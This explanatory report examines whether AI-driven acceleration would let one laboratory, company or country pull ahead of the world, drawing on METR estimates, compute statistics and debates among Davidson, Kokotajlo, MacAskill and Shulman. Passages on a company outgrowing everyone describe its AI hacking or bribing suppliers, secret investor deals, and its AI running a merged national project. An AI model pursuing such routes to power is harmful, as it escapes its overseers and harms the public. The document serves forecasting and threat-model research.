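| Remaining need for people | Agents wait for human input for about 80% of session time | People intervened in over half of successful tasks of 4 to 8 hours |

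Business Today's *Is AI squeezing entry level tech jobs?* describes the company study behind the table's Anthropic figures. The 6 and the 3.1 have different denominators, so they don't show that Anthropic uses agents twice as heavily. Hours of agent time also don't measure how much useful work was done. At Anthropic, the share of interactive sessions spent on setting up, directing and supervising AI rose from 10% in autumn 2025 to 22% in spring 2026.

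Two rivals passed the same milestone within months of each other, which matters more for locality. According to Hyperdimensional's *On Recursive Self-Improvement (Part I)*, all the major American laboratories have begun to automate large parts of their research and engineering. If that is right, automating research doesn't by itself distinguish any one of them from the others.

### How much faster research has become

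The largest reported gains are in code output. Anthropic's *When AI builds itself* reported in June 2026 that each engineer was shipping about eight times as much code as in 2024. For July to September, the share-sale filing put the increase at more than 45 times. Anthropic's estimates of how much AI speeds up its research are much smaller. Benzinga's *Anthropic Raises AI Risk Concerns as Claude Models Show Early Signs* (2026) reports that the company judged in August that AI had made its research significantly faster, but not yet twice as fast as it would be without AI. Its system card for Claude Opus 5.5, released in September, likewise reported no sustained twofold acceleration due to AI.

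Employees' own estimates tend to be higher, and they are hard to trust. METR, a non-profit that evaluates AI systems, criticised Anthropic for relying on a survey of 16 employees in its February 2026 risk report. METR's *Updated Review of "Risks from automated R&D" section* cites earlier research on how hard it is to get well-calibrated answers to such surveys. It adds that Anthropic had overlooked the possibility that AI could substantially accelerate research before it can do all of it.

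METR then made its own estimate, which is the best outside evidence so far. Between 12 August and 29 October 2026, it had access to information on Anthropic's training and computing power, results from unreleased models, and interviews with staff. Diario Popular's *Anthropic acelera casi al doble el desarrollo de sus modelos* reports METR's estimate that, on Anthropic's own index of benchmarks, the company's models had improved 1.9 times as fast since October 2025 as before, with a 95% interval of 1.5 to 2.8. Allowing for other uncertainties, METR thought the true figure could be anywhere from 1.3 to 3.

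Growth in computing power didn't explain the change. METR attributed about 80% of the speed-up to the use of AI in research, though it was very unsure of that percentage. At that percentage, AI alone would have made progress about 1.7 times as fast, which is consistent with Anthropic's view that AI had not yet doubled the pace. Researchers were still using Claude mainly as an assistant.

The index may exaggerate the improvement because it covers tasks that are easy to check and because progress in the comparison period may have been unusually slow. Anthropic could censor the report, and it removed most of the evidence that METR considered most useful, saying the details might help other AI developers. Readers therefore have to take more on METR's word than usual. But if that reason is sincere, Anthropic believes it knows things about AI research that its rivals don't.

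Part of Anthropic's faster pace may have come from catching up, since OpenAI led the Epoch Capabilities Index for most of 2025. The highest score from any firm rose from 150 in August 2025 to 162.5 in June 2026, about 15 points a year, barely above the earlier trend of 14. So Anthropic may have sped up a great deal while the frontier as a whole did not. The frontier may also have sped up after June, or Anthropic's unreleased models may account for much of METR's result.

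### Whether one laboratory's loop sustains itself

A single speed-up can fade, so a local takeoff by this route probably requires each gain to produce a further acceleration. *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement* roughly estimates how close AI research is to meeting this condition. It assumes that algorithmic efficiency grows in proportion to research effort, because both have recently been tripling about once a year. Multiplying algorithmic efficiency by 2.7 adds about 6.5 points to a model's score on the Epoch index. For the process to sustain itself, those 6.5 points must in turn multiply research effort by 2.7, or about 15% more effort for each point.

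The paper puts the actual figure at about 9% a point, compounded. Its baseline is Claude 3.7 Sonnet, which Anthropic released in February 2025, when there was no conclusive evidence that AI made engineers more productive. Claude Opus 4.8 scores 16 points higher. Anthropic's staff later reported a fourfold productivity gain, which the paper spreads over those 16 points. At that rate, a 6.5-point increase multiplies research effort by less than two, and the acceleration dies out.

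According to the paper, the fourfold figure is very likely too high, and a lower figure would put the loop further below the threshold. But 9% is an average over more than a year, and the effect of each point has probably been growing. Two of the paper's contributors write in METR's *Economics of recursive self improvement* (2026) that they can't rule out an extended and rapid acceleration.

The model's output can represent either world output, which pays for more chips and data, or the revenue of a single laboratory. But the model doesn't include rival firms or copying, so it can't show whether a self-sustaining acceleration would be local.

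The calibration also mixes figures for the whole field with figures for a single laboratory. The estimate of algorithmic progress comes from models that many developers published, so it includes what they learned from one another, while the fourfold gain comes from one firm's staff. Suppose a laboratory's own work accounts for only half of the algorithmic progress it uses. Increasing its own effort then has about half the effect, so the laboratory would need about 30% more effort per index point, not 15%, to sustain the loop alone. The whole field could therefore pass the threshold before any single laboratory could with its own research.

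The paper also distinguishes narrow capabilities, which help AI find better algorithms, from the broad ones that customers pay for. Narrow capabilities could accelerate without the broad ones, since a computer can often check whether an algorithm has improved. A laboratory where this happened might pull ahead in research for some time before its revenue reflected the lead.

### How gains reach other laboratories

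Rival AI companies are close by the usual measures. The Arena leaderboard rates models by having people vote on pairs of AI answers. Stanford HAI's *AI Index Report 2026* (2026) reports that in March 2026 Anthropic's best model had 1,503 points, xAI's had 1,495, Google's had 1,494 and OpenAI's had 1,481. If these ratings work like chess ratings, people would prefer Anthropic's answer to OpenAI's about 53% of the time.

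Open-weight models, which anyone can download and run, give some idea of how long a laboratory can keep an ability to itself. Epoch AI estimates that they trail the best closed models by about four months. At the recent pace of progress, that is a gap of about five points on Epoch's index. If progress became 1.9 times as fast and the lag stayed at four months, the gap would be about nine points. Stanford HAI finds that the best closed model led the best open one by 3.3% in March 2026, up from 0.5% in August 2024. If the 3.3% is a percentage of the Arena rating, the lead is about fifty points, and people would prefer the closed model's answer about 57% of the time.

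Knowledge spreads between laboratories in several ways, and a laboratory that keeps its own method secret can't stop another from publishing one that works nearly as well. OpenAI showed an early version of its reasoning model o1 in September 2024 but hid most of the model's reasoning from users. In January 2025 DeepSeek released the weights of R1, the model that came within three points of o1, and a paper on how it had trained the model.

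Researchers also take what they know to new employers. Former OpenAI employees founded Anthropic in 2021, and Meta hired several OpenAI researchers for its new laboratory in 2025. People who change jobs can't take the chips and can't legally take the code, but they remember which experiments failed. Job changes may spread less knowledge as AI does more of the research and people know less about the details.

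A developer can train on a rival's outputs without any contact with the rival's staff. In February 2026 Anthropic accused three Chinese developers of using about 24,000 fraudulent accounts to collect more than 16 million exchanges with Claude for training their own models. In March 2024 US prosecutors charged a former Google engineer with stealing more than 500 confidential files about the company's AI chips and data centres, which he had allegedly copied over about a year.

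These cases show that the routes exist, but not how much of the followers' progress came through them. They also mostly concern improvements that people made, and ordinary sales may matter more for the gains that AI makes possible. If Anthropic's researchers are faster mainly because Claude assists them, engineers elsewhere who use the released version of Claude should get some of the same benefit. They can't buy Anthropic's unreleased models, its internal tools, or the computing power to run as many agents. The filing suggests how quickly that last advantage can grow. At list prices, the value of Anthropic's internal use of Claude rose more than 250-fold between January and September 2026, and since April it has exceeded monthly staff costs, excluding pay in shares.

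Laboratories with similar chips, staff and access to public research may make the same advance at about the same time, so a small gap between them doesn't prove that one copied the other. This weakens the argument that gaps will stay small because knowledge leaks. If laboratories keep level by doing similar research, one could pull ahead quickly if it found something the others didn't.

### Models that rivals cannot use

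Claude Mythos Preview is the best-documented case of a model that most people couldn't use. The forum post *Over eight months of progress in two* uses a graph Anthropic published of its models' scores on its own version of the capabilities index. Claude Opus 4.6 (5 February 2026) scored about 153, and Mythos Preview (7 April) scored about 161. At the earlier pace of nearly 16 points a year, that eight-point gain would have taken six months.

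The "over eight months" in the title comes from a different calculation. Anthropic fitted one trend line to its earlier models and another to its later ones. If the second line begins at Opus 4.6, progress after that point is 4.28 times as fast, so two months of it equal more than eight at the earlier rate. If the line begins one model earlier, at Opus 4.5, progress is only 1.86 times as fast. Because the result depends so heavily on where the second line starts, it is better evidence of one unusually good model than of a new trend. The lower figure is close to METR's later estimate.

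If each point adds 9% to research effort, compounded, an eight-point jump could let a researcher inside the laboratory get about twice as much done with Mythos Preview as with Opus 4.6. This estimate is generous because it relies on the staff's own reports, and the relevant comparison is with whatever model a rival's researchers were using.

OpenAI's researchers probably had a similar model. GPT-5.5 Pro, which OpenAI released later in April, scored about as high on Epoch AI's index. If the two indices are comparable, OpenAI matched Mythos Preview's overall score within weeks of its announcement. That was too little time to train a large model from scratch in response, so OpenAI must have done most of the work in parallel. In June Anthropic released Claude Fable 5, which scored slightly higher. The public therefore waited only weeks for OpenAI to release a model that matched Mythos Preview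 on overall score, and about two months for Anthropic to do so.

The same delay exists at OpenAI, which was running experiments on Astra-class models in July, about six weeks before it began to release GPT-6 Astra. It has also announced results from a mathematics model that it hasn't released. Publishing a proof shows rivals what is possible and lets them study the argument, but it doesn't give them the system that found the proof.

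At the index's usual pace, a head start of six weeks to two months puts a laboratory about two points ahead. At 9% more research effort per point, that is an advantage of perhaps 20%, which would help the laboratory but still let rivals catch up. Outsiders would find it harder to rule out a longer head start. CSET's *When AI Builds AI* warns that an extreme "intelligence explosion" may be difficult to detect or rule out in advance. It also notes that almost all the evidence about automated AI research comes from patchy, voluntary releases by companies.

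### Several laboratories together, or one about to separate

The evidence fits better with several laboratories accelerating side by side than with one already pulling away. If Anthropic had progressed 1.9 times as fast as before for a year, starting level with a rival that kept to the old pace of 14 points a year on Epoch AI's index, it would have finished almost 13 points ahead. That is much more than any firm's lead on the index since 2024. In August 2026, Anthropic led OpenAI by less than one point. Anthropic itself doesn't seem to regard its lead as secure, since according to The Next Web it argued in June that a pause by one laboratory would only change who leads.

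The eight-point gap between Anthropic and Google in August fits this picture less well. The two laboratories at the top that month have also published the most detailed evidence of AI-assisted research. AI-assisted research may not explain their lead, since better models also make better research assistants, and Google and Meta may have disclosed less. But a takeoff could become more local without a single winner if two or three laboratories pull ahead of the rest.

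Today's small gaps between laboratories also aren't strong evidence that none will pull ahead later. If the feedback loop isn't yet self-sustaining, the gaps should be small whether or not one laboratory eventually pulls ahead. Todd, in *Are the last 3 months the start of an AI acceleration?*, concluded in May 2026 that AI had made researchers noticeably more productive, though probably not enough for a large acceleration. He also suggested watching the price of computing, which should rise if algorithms improve quickly relative to the supply of chips. A rise could reveal an acceleration, but it wouldn't show whose algorithms had improved, because everyone pays roughly the same market price.

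The most useful data would compare laboratories. *Anthropic says Claude 'leads' 26 percent of its AI R&D work* (Campbell, 2026) reports that Anthropic thinks any leading developer could build the same automation index from its own records, with outsiders to check it. If several did and their figures rose together, it would be more likely that the laboratories were advancing together. If one laboratory's figure rose much faster and its models then improved faster too, that would be evidence that it was pulling ahead. *Measuring AI R&D Automation* (Chan, Padarath and colleagues, 2026) proposes a wider set of measures for tracking automation and its effects.

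Laboratories could also record when each model first reached a given score internally and when they released it. A growing delay between the two would mean that public leaderboards were becoming a worse guide to who was ahead. It would be equally useful to know what share of a new model's improvements came from the laboratory's own research, and how many of those improvements AI had found. *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement* asks laboratories to report the share of technical advances that AI produces and their spending on running AI for research. The paper found no public data on that spending.

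Much of this information is commercially sensitive, as Anthropic's cuts to METR's report show. Outside evaluators may be able to get around this problem. According to Ghaffary's *Anthropic says Claude drives over 25% of its research and development*, Anthropic plans to take in evaluators from several organisations and give them access comparable to its own employees'. An evaluator with the same access at two rival laboratories could report whether the gap between their best internal models was growing, without revealing how either model worked.

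## When the unit is a country and not a firm

A laboratory's improvements can reach its rivals without leaving the country. An engineer can move from OpenAI to Anthropic without applying for a visa, and both companies can rent chips from the same cloud providers. US export controls, meanwhile, limit which chips their Chinese competitors can buy. A takeoff could therefore spread across American firms and still be local, in the sense that the United States pulls ahead of other countries.

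Measured by AI computing power, the United States has already outgrown the rest of the world, though no American firm has. Epoch AI's *Geopolitics of AI* estimates that 72% of the world's AI computing power since 2022 has ended up in the United States, more than two and a half times as much as in all other countries combined. Google, the largest owner, has only about a quarter of the world total.

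### Local for a country, global for its firms

The earlier model of a leader and its copiers shows how a country can produce most of the total even if no single firm does. Suppose a leading firm grows at a rate of 5 a year. Rivals in the same country copy it at a rate of 10 a year and settle at 67% of its level. Foreign rivals differ only in copying more slowly, at a rate of 1 a year, so they settle at 17%. If the leader has four domestic rivals and ten foreign ones, it produces about 19% of the total and its country produces about 69%.

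A firm can also outgrow the world when no country does. Suppose world output is 100 units, and one firm produces 60 of them by running robots and data centres in twelve countries, 5 units in each. If everyone else in each of those countries produces 2 units, no country produces more than 7% of world output.

Gross domestic product (GDP) would show this takeoff as global because it counts output in the country where it is produced, whoever owns the producer. National income counts earnings in the country where the recipients live, so if all the firm's shareholders lived in one country, that country might have most of the world's income while producing little of its output. Ireland is a mild example of a gap between the two measures. Foreign companies produce so much of its GDP that its statistics office publishes a modified measure of national income to show what Irish residents earn.

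### How accelerating growth widens a head start

Tom Davidson, a researcher at Forethought, asked in 2025 whether the country that leads in AI could outgrow the rest of the world economically without attacking anyone. He set aside whether other countries would use force to stop it, and described his conclusions as tentative.

Davidson starts with ordinary growth. American output is about eight times Britain's. If both economies grow at the same steady rate, American output will still be about eight times Britain's in a hundred years, so a head start never turns into dominance.

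Davidson expects this to change once AI and robots can do almost all work. An economy could then use its output to build more AI and robots, whose labour would produce more output, so growth would keep speeding up. He acknowledges that most economists don't expect AGI to accelerate growth much.

In his simplest case, countries neither trade nor copy one another, and each country's output *Y* follows the curve

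*Y*(*t*) = *Y*₀/(1 − *kY*₀*t*),

where *Y*₀ is its starting output and *k* is a constant. On this curve, a country's growth rate is proportional to its size. Suppose one country starts with an output of 1.5 and another with 1, and *k* is 0.02 a year. The larger country then starts out growing at 3% a year and the smaller one at 2%.

| Years | Larger country's output | Smaller country's output | Larger country's share of the two |
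|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1.5 | 1 | 60% |
| 20 | 3.75 | 1.67 | 69% |
| 30 | 15 | 2.5 | 86% |
| 33 | 150 | 2.94 | 98% |

The larger country passes 99% about two months after year 33, shortly before the formula gives it infinite output. No real economy could follow the curve that far, but Davidson's argument doesn't require it to. In his simpler calculation, two countries are on the same accelerating path and the leader's output is 50% larger. At 3% growth, the leader is about fourteen years ahead, and that lead stays the same as both countries speed up. If output eventually doubles every two years, fourteen years is seven doublings, so the leader produces 128 times as much as the other country, or more than 99% of their combined output.

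So a country could pass 99% of world output by this route only if output began doubling every couple of years or faster. Davidson thinks the most advanced technology might eventually let output double in weeks.

MacAskill and Moorhouse (2025), in *Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion*, illustrate the same effect with a curve that never becomes infinite. The follower's output is *e*^(*t*²), and the leader is on the same curve but one period ahead, so its output is *e*^((*t*+1)²). Dividing the second by the first gives

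*e*^((*t*+1)² − *t*²) = *e*^(2*t*+1).

| *t* | Follower's output | Leader's output | Leader ÷ follower | Leader's share of the two |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1 | 2.7 | 2.7 | 73% |
| 1 | 2.7 | 55 | 20 | 95% |
| 2 | 55 | 8,103 | 148 | 99.3% |

The leader is about 20 times larger than the follower at *t* = 1 and about 150 times larger at *t* = 2, even though the follower always reaches the leader's level exactly one period later. The leader's growth rate is 2(*t* + 1) per period and the follower's is 2*t*. Because the difference is always 2, the log odds of the leader's share rise linearly even as both economies accelerate. With ordinary exponential growth, *e*^*t*, the leader would stay 2.7 times as large as the follower.

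These ratios depend heavily on the size of the head start. In the example, the leader is 2.7 times as large as the follower at *t* = 0. By Davidson's rough figures, the United States produces 25% of world output and China 20%, a ratio of only 1.25. On the same curve, that ratio corresponds to a head start of a little less than half a period. The United States would then be about three times China's size at *t* = 1 and eight times at *t* = 2. It has no head start over the rest of the world combined, which produces three times as much as it does.

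### Trade, suppliers and copying

Trade is the first obstacle Davidson considers. If the other 75% of the world economy traded as a single economy, it would grow faster than the United States. The United States would then need more than half of world output to pull ahead.

Davidson finds it quite plausible that a lead in AI would take the United States past half of world output. He notes that Britain's share rose from 1% to 8% between 1500 and 1900. If American output grew eightfold relative to everyone else's, its share would rise from 25% to about 72%, and a similar rise would take China to two thirds.

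But much of Britain's rise came before industry had transformed its economy. Between 1820 and 1870, its share of world output less than doubled. The same proportional rise would take the United States to about 38%, well short of the half it needs.

No country is self-sufficient, either. ASML, a Dutch company, is the only maker of the machines that print the most advanced chips, and TSMC in Taiwan manufactures most of those chips. A country that suddenly stopped trading would have to rediscover what its suppliers know. Davidson imagines that output falls to a third everywhere, in which case a country that started with more than half of the world's output would still be ahead. He thinks a government might accept a brief loss to gain lasting dominance, separate its economy gradually, or threaten separation to negotiate better terms.

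The example assumes that the break hurts everyone equally. If a country with 60% of world output loses two thirds of its output while the rest of the world loses half, both end up producing the same amount. A leader that relies on foreign chip-making equipment might well lose more than the countries that supply that equipment.

Davidson considers copying the most serious obstacle to one country pulling ahead, because it helped Japan and China grow so quickly in the twentieth century. Copying would be very hard to prevent. OpenAI made o1 much easier to reproduce just by announcing it with a graph of how its performance improved with more computing. A rival country can also copy an imported robot by taking it apart.

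The incentives of individual firms make the problem worse. When an American firm sells advanced robots to a German one, both benefit. Germans also learn something about making robots, which lowers the future American share of world output, but the American firm has no reason to care. To prevent this, the US government would have to forbid many profitable sales, making its own citizens poorer in the short run.

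Davidson thinks such sales would be enormous. After AGI, American companies might have a near-unlimited supply of mental work, but most of the world's factories, raw materials and manual workers are in other countries. In his example, American AI tells German workers how to build better robots with the machines they already have. Those robots then build the next generation in Germany, so production keeps growing outside the United States. If several AI companies compete for the work, their German customers might keep most of the gains.

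Davidson concludes that the leading country probably could outgrow the rest of the world, but only with a large and well-coordinated effort to stop its technology from spreading. He thinks this would most likely happen if a group of allies extended today's chip export controls against authoritarian countries. It could also happen if a small group seized power in the leading country and used obedient AI to control its trade.

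### Resources in space

Davidson's second argument applies even if the leader grows no faster than other countries on Earth. Less than a billionth of the Sun's energy reaches Earth. A country that collected most of the rest would have far more energy than everyone else, and might become overwhelmingly dominant without taking anything another country was already using.

It is unclear whether a country with 60% of world output could claim much more than 60% of those resources, since other countries would have strong reasons to try to stop it. If every country claimed resources in proportion to its output, shares would stay the same. Davidson thinks the first to arrive might be able to take nearly everything, but he leaves the question open.

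MacAskill and Moorhouse argue that the first to arrive in space might have an advantage, because a latecomer has to lift its equipment out of Earth's gravity while an established space industry can build from materials already there. They also compare space with the land Russia acquired. Russia had better military technology than its neighbours and expanded its territory fiftyfold between the mid-1500s and 1900, and the modern Russian state remains powerful largely because it inherited that land.

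Even without a winner-take-all race, space could make a temporary lead permanent. Suppose a country reaches 90% of world output because its technology is better. Once its technology nears the limits of what is possible, other countries can copy it and catch up. But if the leader has claimed 90% of the solar system's resources by then, the others will still be behind after they match its technology. MacAskill and Moorhouse suggest agreeing on clear rules beforehand, so that a violation would be obvious and other countries would be more likely to act while they still could.

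### Whether a company or a small state could do it

Kokotajlo disagreed with Davidson about how much effort the leader would need. He argued, as in his earlier work on a single project's lead, that people copy and spy at a human pace. If the leading country innovated a hundred times faster than normal, foreign engineers who took months to understand a new product would be learning to make something obsolete. Davidson asked why copying wouldn't speed up as much as designing, since it should be easier to work from an existing product than from nothing.

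Davidson assumed that other countries would also have advanced AI, either their own or rented from the leader, while Kokotajlo assumed that only one country would have it for some months. Davidson then estimated that in a very fast takeoff, a six-month lead might be like having a thousand times as many researchers, each much smarter and thinking four times as fast. He accepted that a country so far behind might be unable to copy the leader in time.

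Kokotajlo thought that even a small state such as Israel might outgrow the world if it had a six-month lead and nobody attacked or blockaded it. It could sell software, drugs and films, spend the income on minerals and other materials, and build highly advanced factories while larger countries were still converting theirs. He conceded that the Americans would soon catch up if Israel had only 5% of the world's computing power and the United States had more than ten times as much, so his example requires an unlikely lead.

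Davidson replied that an Israeli AI company would do most of its business outside Israel. Unless the company merged with the government and concentrated its investment at home, Israel would outgrow the world only if the company did so by itself. He had the same doubt about the United States. A project that can outgrow everyone alone may leave the rest of its country behind too. If it needs partners, the foreign firms ASML and TSMC have as much to offer as most American firms. So the gains would stay within the country only if the government kept them there.

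A company acting alone would first need a monopoly on the best AI, which Forethought thinks it might gain by automating its research and then buying most of the world's AI chips. It would then have to win the race for physical capital before a rival caught up. One advantage a company has over a country is that its management can refuse sales that would help others copy it. Davidson considered success unlikely but plausible.

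Suppliers could make that race harder to win. ASML might demand a large share of the profits for its cooperation, or wait six months and deal with the runner-up. Kokotajlo replied that the leading company's AI could hack ASML, bribe its employees or hire its suppliers. Davidson thought hacking would fail because ASML keeps its most valuable knowledge on isolated machines and in people's heads. Its suppliers would also need many months to replace what had taken them years to deliver.

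Foreign governments could take a share too. Output from an American company's factory in Germany is part of German GDP, and Germany can tax it. Kokotajlo compared such factories to the mines, plantations and railways that Europeans built in Africa, the Americas and India, where local people gained little from having the property there. Davidson agreed that the comparison was chilling. It suggests that taxation protects a host country only while it is strong enough to collect the tax.

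Davidson came to think a company had a better chance of overtaking everyone else than he had supposed, though he would still bet against it. In the most plausible case he described, the company has a six-month lead and starts with about $250 billion of physical capital. To overtake the $400 trillion owned by everyone else within those six months, its capital would have to double almost eleven times, or about once every seventeen days. The case begins with capital doubling every month, so the doubling time would have to keep falling.

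### Computing power and capability by country

The American share of computing power is large by every available count, but the counts measure different things. The Council of Economic Advisers' *Artificial Intelligence and the Great Divergence* (2026), a White House paper, puts the share at 74% in May 2025, based on a database of large computing clusters that covers only 10% to 20% of the world's total. Epoch AI's figure of 72% comes from customs records and domestic production, so the close agreement makes both figures more credible.

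A chip's location doesn't show who uses or owns it. *Trends in AI Supercomputers* (2025) points out that many of the systems it counts are available remotely through cloud services. A company with headquarters in one country can also build data centres in another.

| What is counted | United States | China |
|---|---|---|
| World output (Davidson's rough figures) | 25% | 20% |
| AI computing power, by location, since 2022 | 72% | About 10% |
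| AI computing power, by owner, end of 2025 | At least 71%, from five companies | Just over 5% |
| Private investment in AI, 2024 | $109 billion | $9 billion |

According to Epoch AI, Chinese companies together own less AI computing power than any one of the largest American cloud companies, and their share has fallen. But the ownership figure excludes smuggled chips. Epoch AI's central estimate is that smugglers had brought the equivalent of 660,000 H100s into China by the end of 2025, about a third of the country's total. Adding them would raise China's share from just over 5% to about 8%. The investment figures are also incomplete, because the Chinese government spends heavily on AI. The Council of Economic Advisers cites an estimate of $56 billion for 2025.

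The gap in capability is much smaller. The UK AI Security Institute, which tests advanced models for the British government, has put it at four to seven months on cybersecurity tasks. This roughly matches the Epoch Capabilities Index, where the best Chinese models were at most about seven months behind Anthropic's in August 2026.

Only Anthropic and OpenAI were clearly ahead of the best Chinese firms in capability, so calling this an American lead is also misleading. The other American laboratories are about level with China's. In computing power, the United States has pulled ahead as a country, though its individual firms have not.

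China has stayed within months of the leaders with perhaps a seventh as much computing power as is located in the United States, which is evidence that ideas cross the border quite easily. It is weaker evidence about a later period when AI does most of the research. A country with seven times as many chips could then run far more AI researchers, so its lead in computing power might become a growing lead in capability.

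AI use is much more global than AI production. The United States accounted for only 19% of traffic to ChatGPT in November 2025, according to the Council of Economic Advisers. This fits Davidson's expectation that American firms will sell their AI wherever they can.

### A second great divergence

The White House paper takes its title from the Great Divergence, the period when industrialising countries grew much richer than the rest. It asks whether AI will cause another but gives no definite answer. It also has a political purpose, since it ends by praising the administration's AI policies.

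The Council of Economic Advisers limits its analysis to AI that can't do everything people do. The studies it cites estimate that such AI will raise output by 1% to 45%, mostly over about ten years. Even if American output rose by 45% and nobody else's changed, the American share of world output would rise only from 25% to about 33%. That would change world affairs greatly, but the United States would still be far from outgrowing everyone else.

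The paper mentions but sets aside a 2001 model by Hanson in which machines do all human tasks and the economy grows 45% a year. If only the United States grew that fast and everyone else grew at 3%, it would produce more than half of world output in a little over three years. Whether the result is a modest divergence or a local takeoff therefore depends mostly on whether machines do all human tasks, the case the paper excludes.

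Even with more limited AI, it is uncertain whether poorer countries could keep up. The Council of Economic Advisers notes that the last 25 years brought a "great convergence", in which many developing countries grew faster than the richest ones. But over a longer period, the gap widened. The economist Lant Pritchett estimated in 1997 that the ratio of income per person in the richest country to that in the poorest rose from about nine in 1870 to about 45 by 1990. The poorest countries could in principle have copied the same machines that Japan did, so access to technology wasn't enough to keep up.

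AI may repeat this pattern. Middle-income countries accounted for half of all use of generative AI in 2024, more than their share of the world economy, while low-income countries accounted for less than 1%. The White House paper attributes the low-income countries' small share partly to a lack of electricity. It suggests that poor countries might skip a stage, as many did when they adopted mobile phones without first building landline networks. But people who use foreign AI on their phones are customers of the leading country, and their access doesn't by itself give their own country the means to build AI.

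The paper also cites *Will the AI revolution cause a great divergence?*, a 2022 study by Cristian Alonso and colleagues. In that study, the outcome depends on which workers AI replaces. If it mainly replaces unskilled workers, rich countries pull further ahead. Cheap labour has been one of the main things poor countries could offer foreign manufacturers, and robots would make it less valuable.

A poorer country might still catch up by building factories faster than anyone else, so the country that builds the best AI may not gain the most from it. MacAskill and Moorhouse imagine automated factories that can reproduce themselves in two years. If a country uses 75% of its factories to build more, its stock grows 1.75-fold every two years, compared with 1.25-fold for a country that uses only 25%. If both started with the same number of factories, the first would have more than five times as many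 as the second after ten years and almost thirty times as many after twenty. MacAskill and Moorhouse worry that authoritarian governments may be more willing to make this choice, because they can impose high saving and ignore environmental rules.

### How governments change the unit

A government can make a takeoff more local by merging AI projects, even without any technical advance. If the US government nationalised the five best-equipped American laboratories, merged their work and secured the chips that some of them rent, a single project would have up to half of the world's AI computing power, more than three times as much as any of the laboratories used at the end of 2025. Kokotajlo finds it all too plausible that a leading company would propose such a merger as a way to beat China, and arrange for its own AI and managers to run the merged project.

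Nationalisation would also change what the leader is willing to sell. Competing American firms sell to foreigners because a rival will do so if they don't. A single national project could refuse, which would remove one of Davidson's main reasons for expecting technology to spread. Nationalisation would also remove the domestic rivals that might have restrained the leader.

Export controls make copying across the border harder while leaving the firms separate. The United States first restricted sales of AI chips and chip-making equipment to China in October 2022, and tightened the rules in 2023 and 2024. Epoch AI estimates that Huawei, China's main maker of AI chips, will produce less than 4% as much AI computing power as Nvidia in 2026. If Huawei has no access to foreign memory chips, that figure could fall to around 1% by 2028. China is 2.7 times as exposed as the United States to disruptions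 in semiconductor supply.

Some chips still get past the controls. China recorded $3.8 billion of server imports from Malaysia in 2024 and 2025, while Malaysia recorded only $0.6 billion of exports to China, a difference that Epoch AI considers consistent with large-scale smuggling. Chip controls also do little to stop published research from spreading. The controls can therefore keep computing power concentrated in one country while its lead in capability remains small.

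An alliance is more self-sufficient than any of its members. In December 2025 the United States launched Pax Silica, a partnership on AI supply chains whose members include Japan, which makes chip-manufacturing equipment, and Qatar, which invests in data centres. A bloc that includes the Netherlands and Taiwan would also have ASML and TSMC, so suppliers that might hold back an American company would instead be helping the alliance.

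Davidson calculates that the United States and its allies already produce slightly more than half of world output. His rounded figures for the United States, the European Union, Japan, Britain, Canada and Australia add up to 50.5%, so the bloc would lose its majority if Australia left. If we adjust for lower prices in poorer countries, as the International Monetary Fund does in one of its measures, the same countries produce less than 40%. In Davidson's model of accelerating growth, that difference would decide which side pulls ahead.

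Success could also divide the alliance. Davidson imagines 100 people with equal shares of world output. Any 51 of them could trade only with one another and outgrow the other 49. Then 26 of the 51 could do the same to the remaining 25, and so on. People who foresaw this might refuse to join the 51. Davidson thinks a shared ideology such as democracy could hold a bloc together, or that AI might help its members make binding promises. This risk is smaller for a single country, because its government can stop part of the economy from breaking away.

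## Written scenarios and expert forecasts

The writer of a scenario has to decide who builds the AI, how it earns money and why nobody copies it, so writing one can reveal assumptions that an abstract argument leaves unstated. But each event added to a scenario makes the whole less likely to come true. If a scenario has ten steps, each with an 80% chance given the ones before, the chance that all ten happen is about 11%. Scenarios are therefore more useful for showing what else someone who believes in local or global takeoff has to believe than for predicting which will happen.

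### Hanson's economy of ems

Hanson described a global takeoff in *Emulations Go Foom*, one of the 2008 posts that Hanson and Yudkowsky reprint with their comments. To investors, the exclusive right to make an em (an emulated human brain) that costs less than most human wages would be worth trillions of dollars. Hanson expected dozens of groups to try once a project with a 1% chance of success cost less than a billion dollars, which was under 0.002% of world output at the time. Most would run out of money within a decade, and the others would learn from each failure what not to try. Eventually one project would produce an em that was clearly sane and cooperative.

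Hanson couldn't think of many different ways to emulate a brain, so he thought rivals could probably copy the successful one without starting again. The leader would probably be little more than a year ahead. It would then try to make brain emulations, or ems, cheaper, and Hanson expected costs to fall by several orders of magnitude before the easy savings ran out. The first project to build an em might not be the first to sell one or to reach the much lower costs that bring in most of the revenue. Regulators and customers could take months or years to accept ems. After that, ems in many firms would design better chips and cheaper ems, and the whole economy would grow faster. In *The Age of Em*, Hanson expects it to double roughly every month.

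In such an economy, if the leader and its rival both double in size every month, a twelve-month lead makes the leader 4,096 (2¹²) times as large as its rival, while a one-month lead makes it only twice as large. Hanson's takeoff therefore stays global only if rivals nearly close the gap while ems are still too expensive to speed up the economy. They might, because news of the first em would attract huge investment in competing projects.

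In a guest post for the debate, the economist James Miller also expected plenty of warning. He imagined that the first em might run on billions of dollars' worth of rented hardware and take ten seconds to think what a person thinks in one. Everyone would then expect ems to become cheap, and Miller suspected that governments would spend trillions on their own projects. This would give followers time to catch up, but also make the leader more likely to be a country than a firm.

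### Shulman's reply

Shulman accepted Hanson's premise of brain emulation but thought one project could use the technology to get far ahead of everyone else. In *Brain Emulation and Hard Takeoff*, he argued that the turning point comes when running an emulation of a researcher costs less than hiring a human one. The project can then copy its best engineers, run the copies at high speed until they have learned the skills they lack, and copy them again. This lets it expand its workforce by adding hardware instead of finding more skilled people.

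Let *h* be the amount of hardware the project has, *e* the number of em researchers it can run on each unit of hardware, and *s* the research it has done so far, in researcher-years. Then

d*s*/d*t* = *h* · *e*(*s*).

Research makes the software more efficient, which raises *e* and so produces more researchers. Suppose *e* = *cs*, where *s* is the stock of research and *c* is a constant. The stock then grows exponentially at the rate *hc*, where *h* is the amount of hardware. If *hc* is 0.1 a year, the stock doubles about every seven years. With a thousand times as much hardware, the stock doubles about every two and a half days.

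This result depends on how quickly returns diminish. If *e* grows only with the square root of *s*, each doubling takes about 1.4 times as long as the one before, so the burst gradually slows down. A thousand times the hardware still makes every doubling a thousand times faster.

Shulman thought a government could simply give the project its server farms. A private firm could raise money without revealing what it had, for example by having its ems write books and computer games and selling them through an existing company. It could also make secret deals with a few dozen billionaires and chief executives. Shulman expected a government to seize the technology if it found out.

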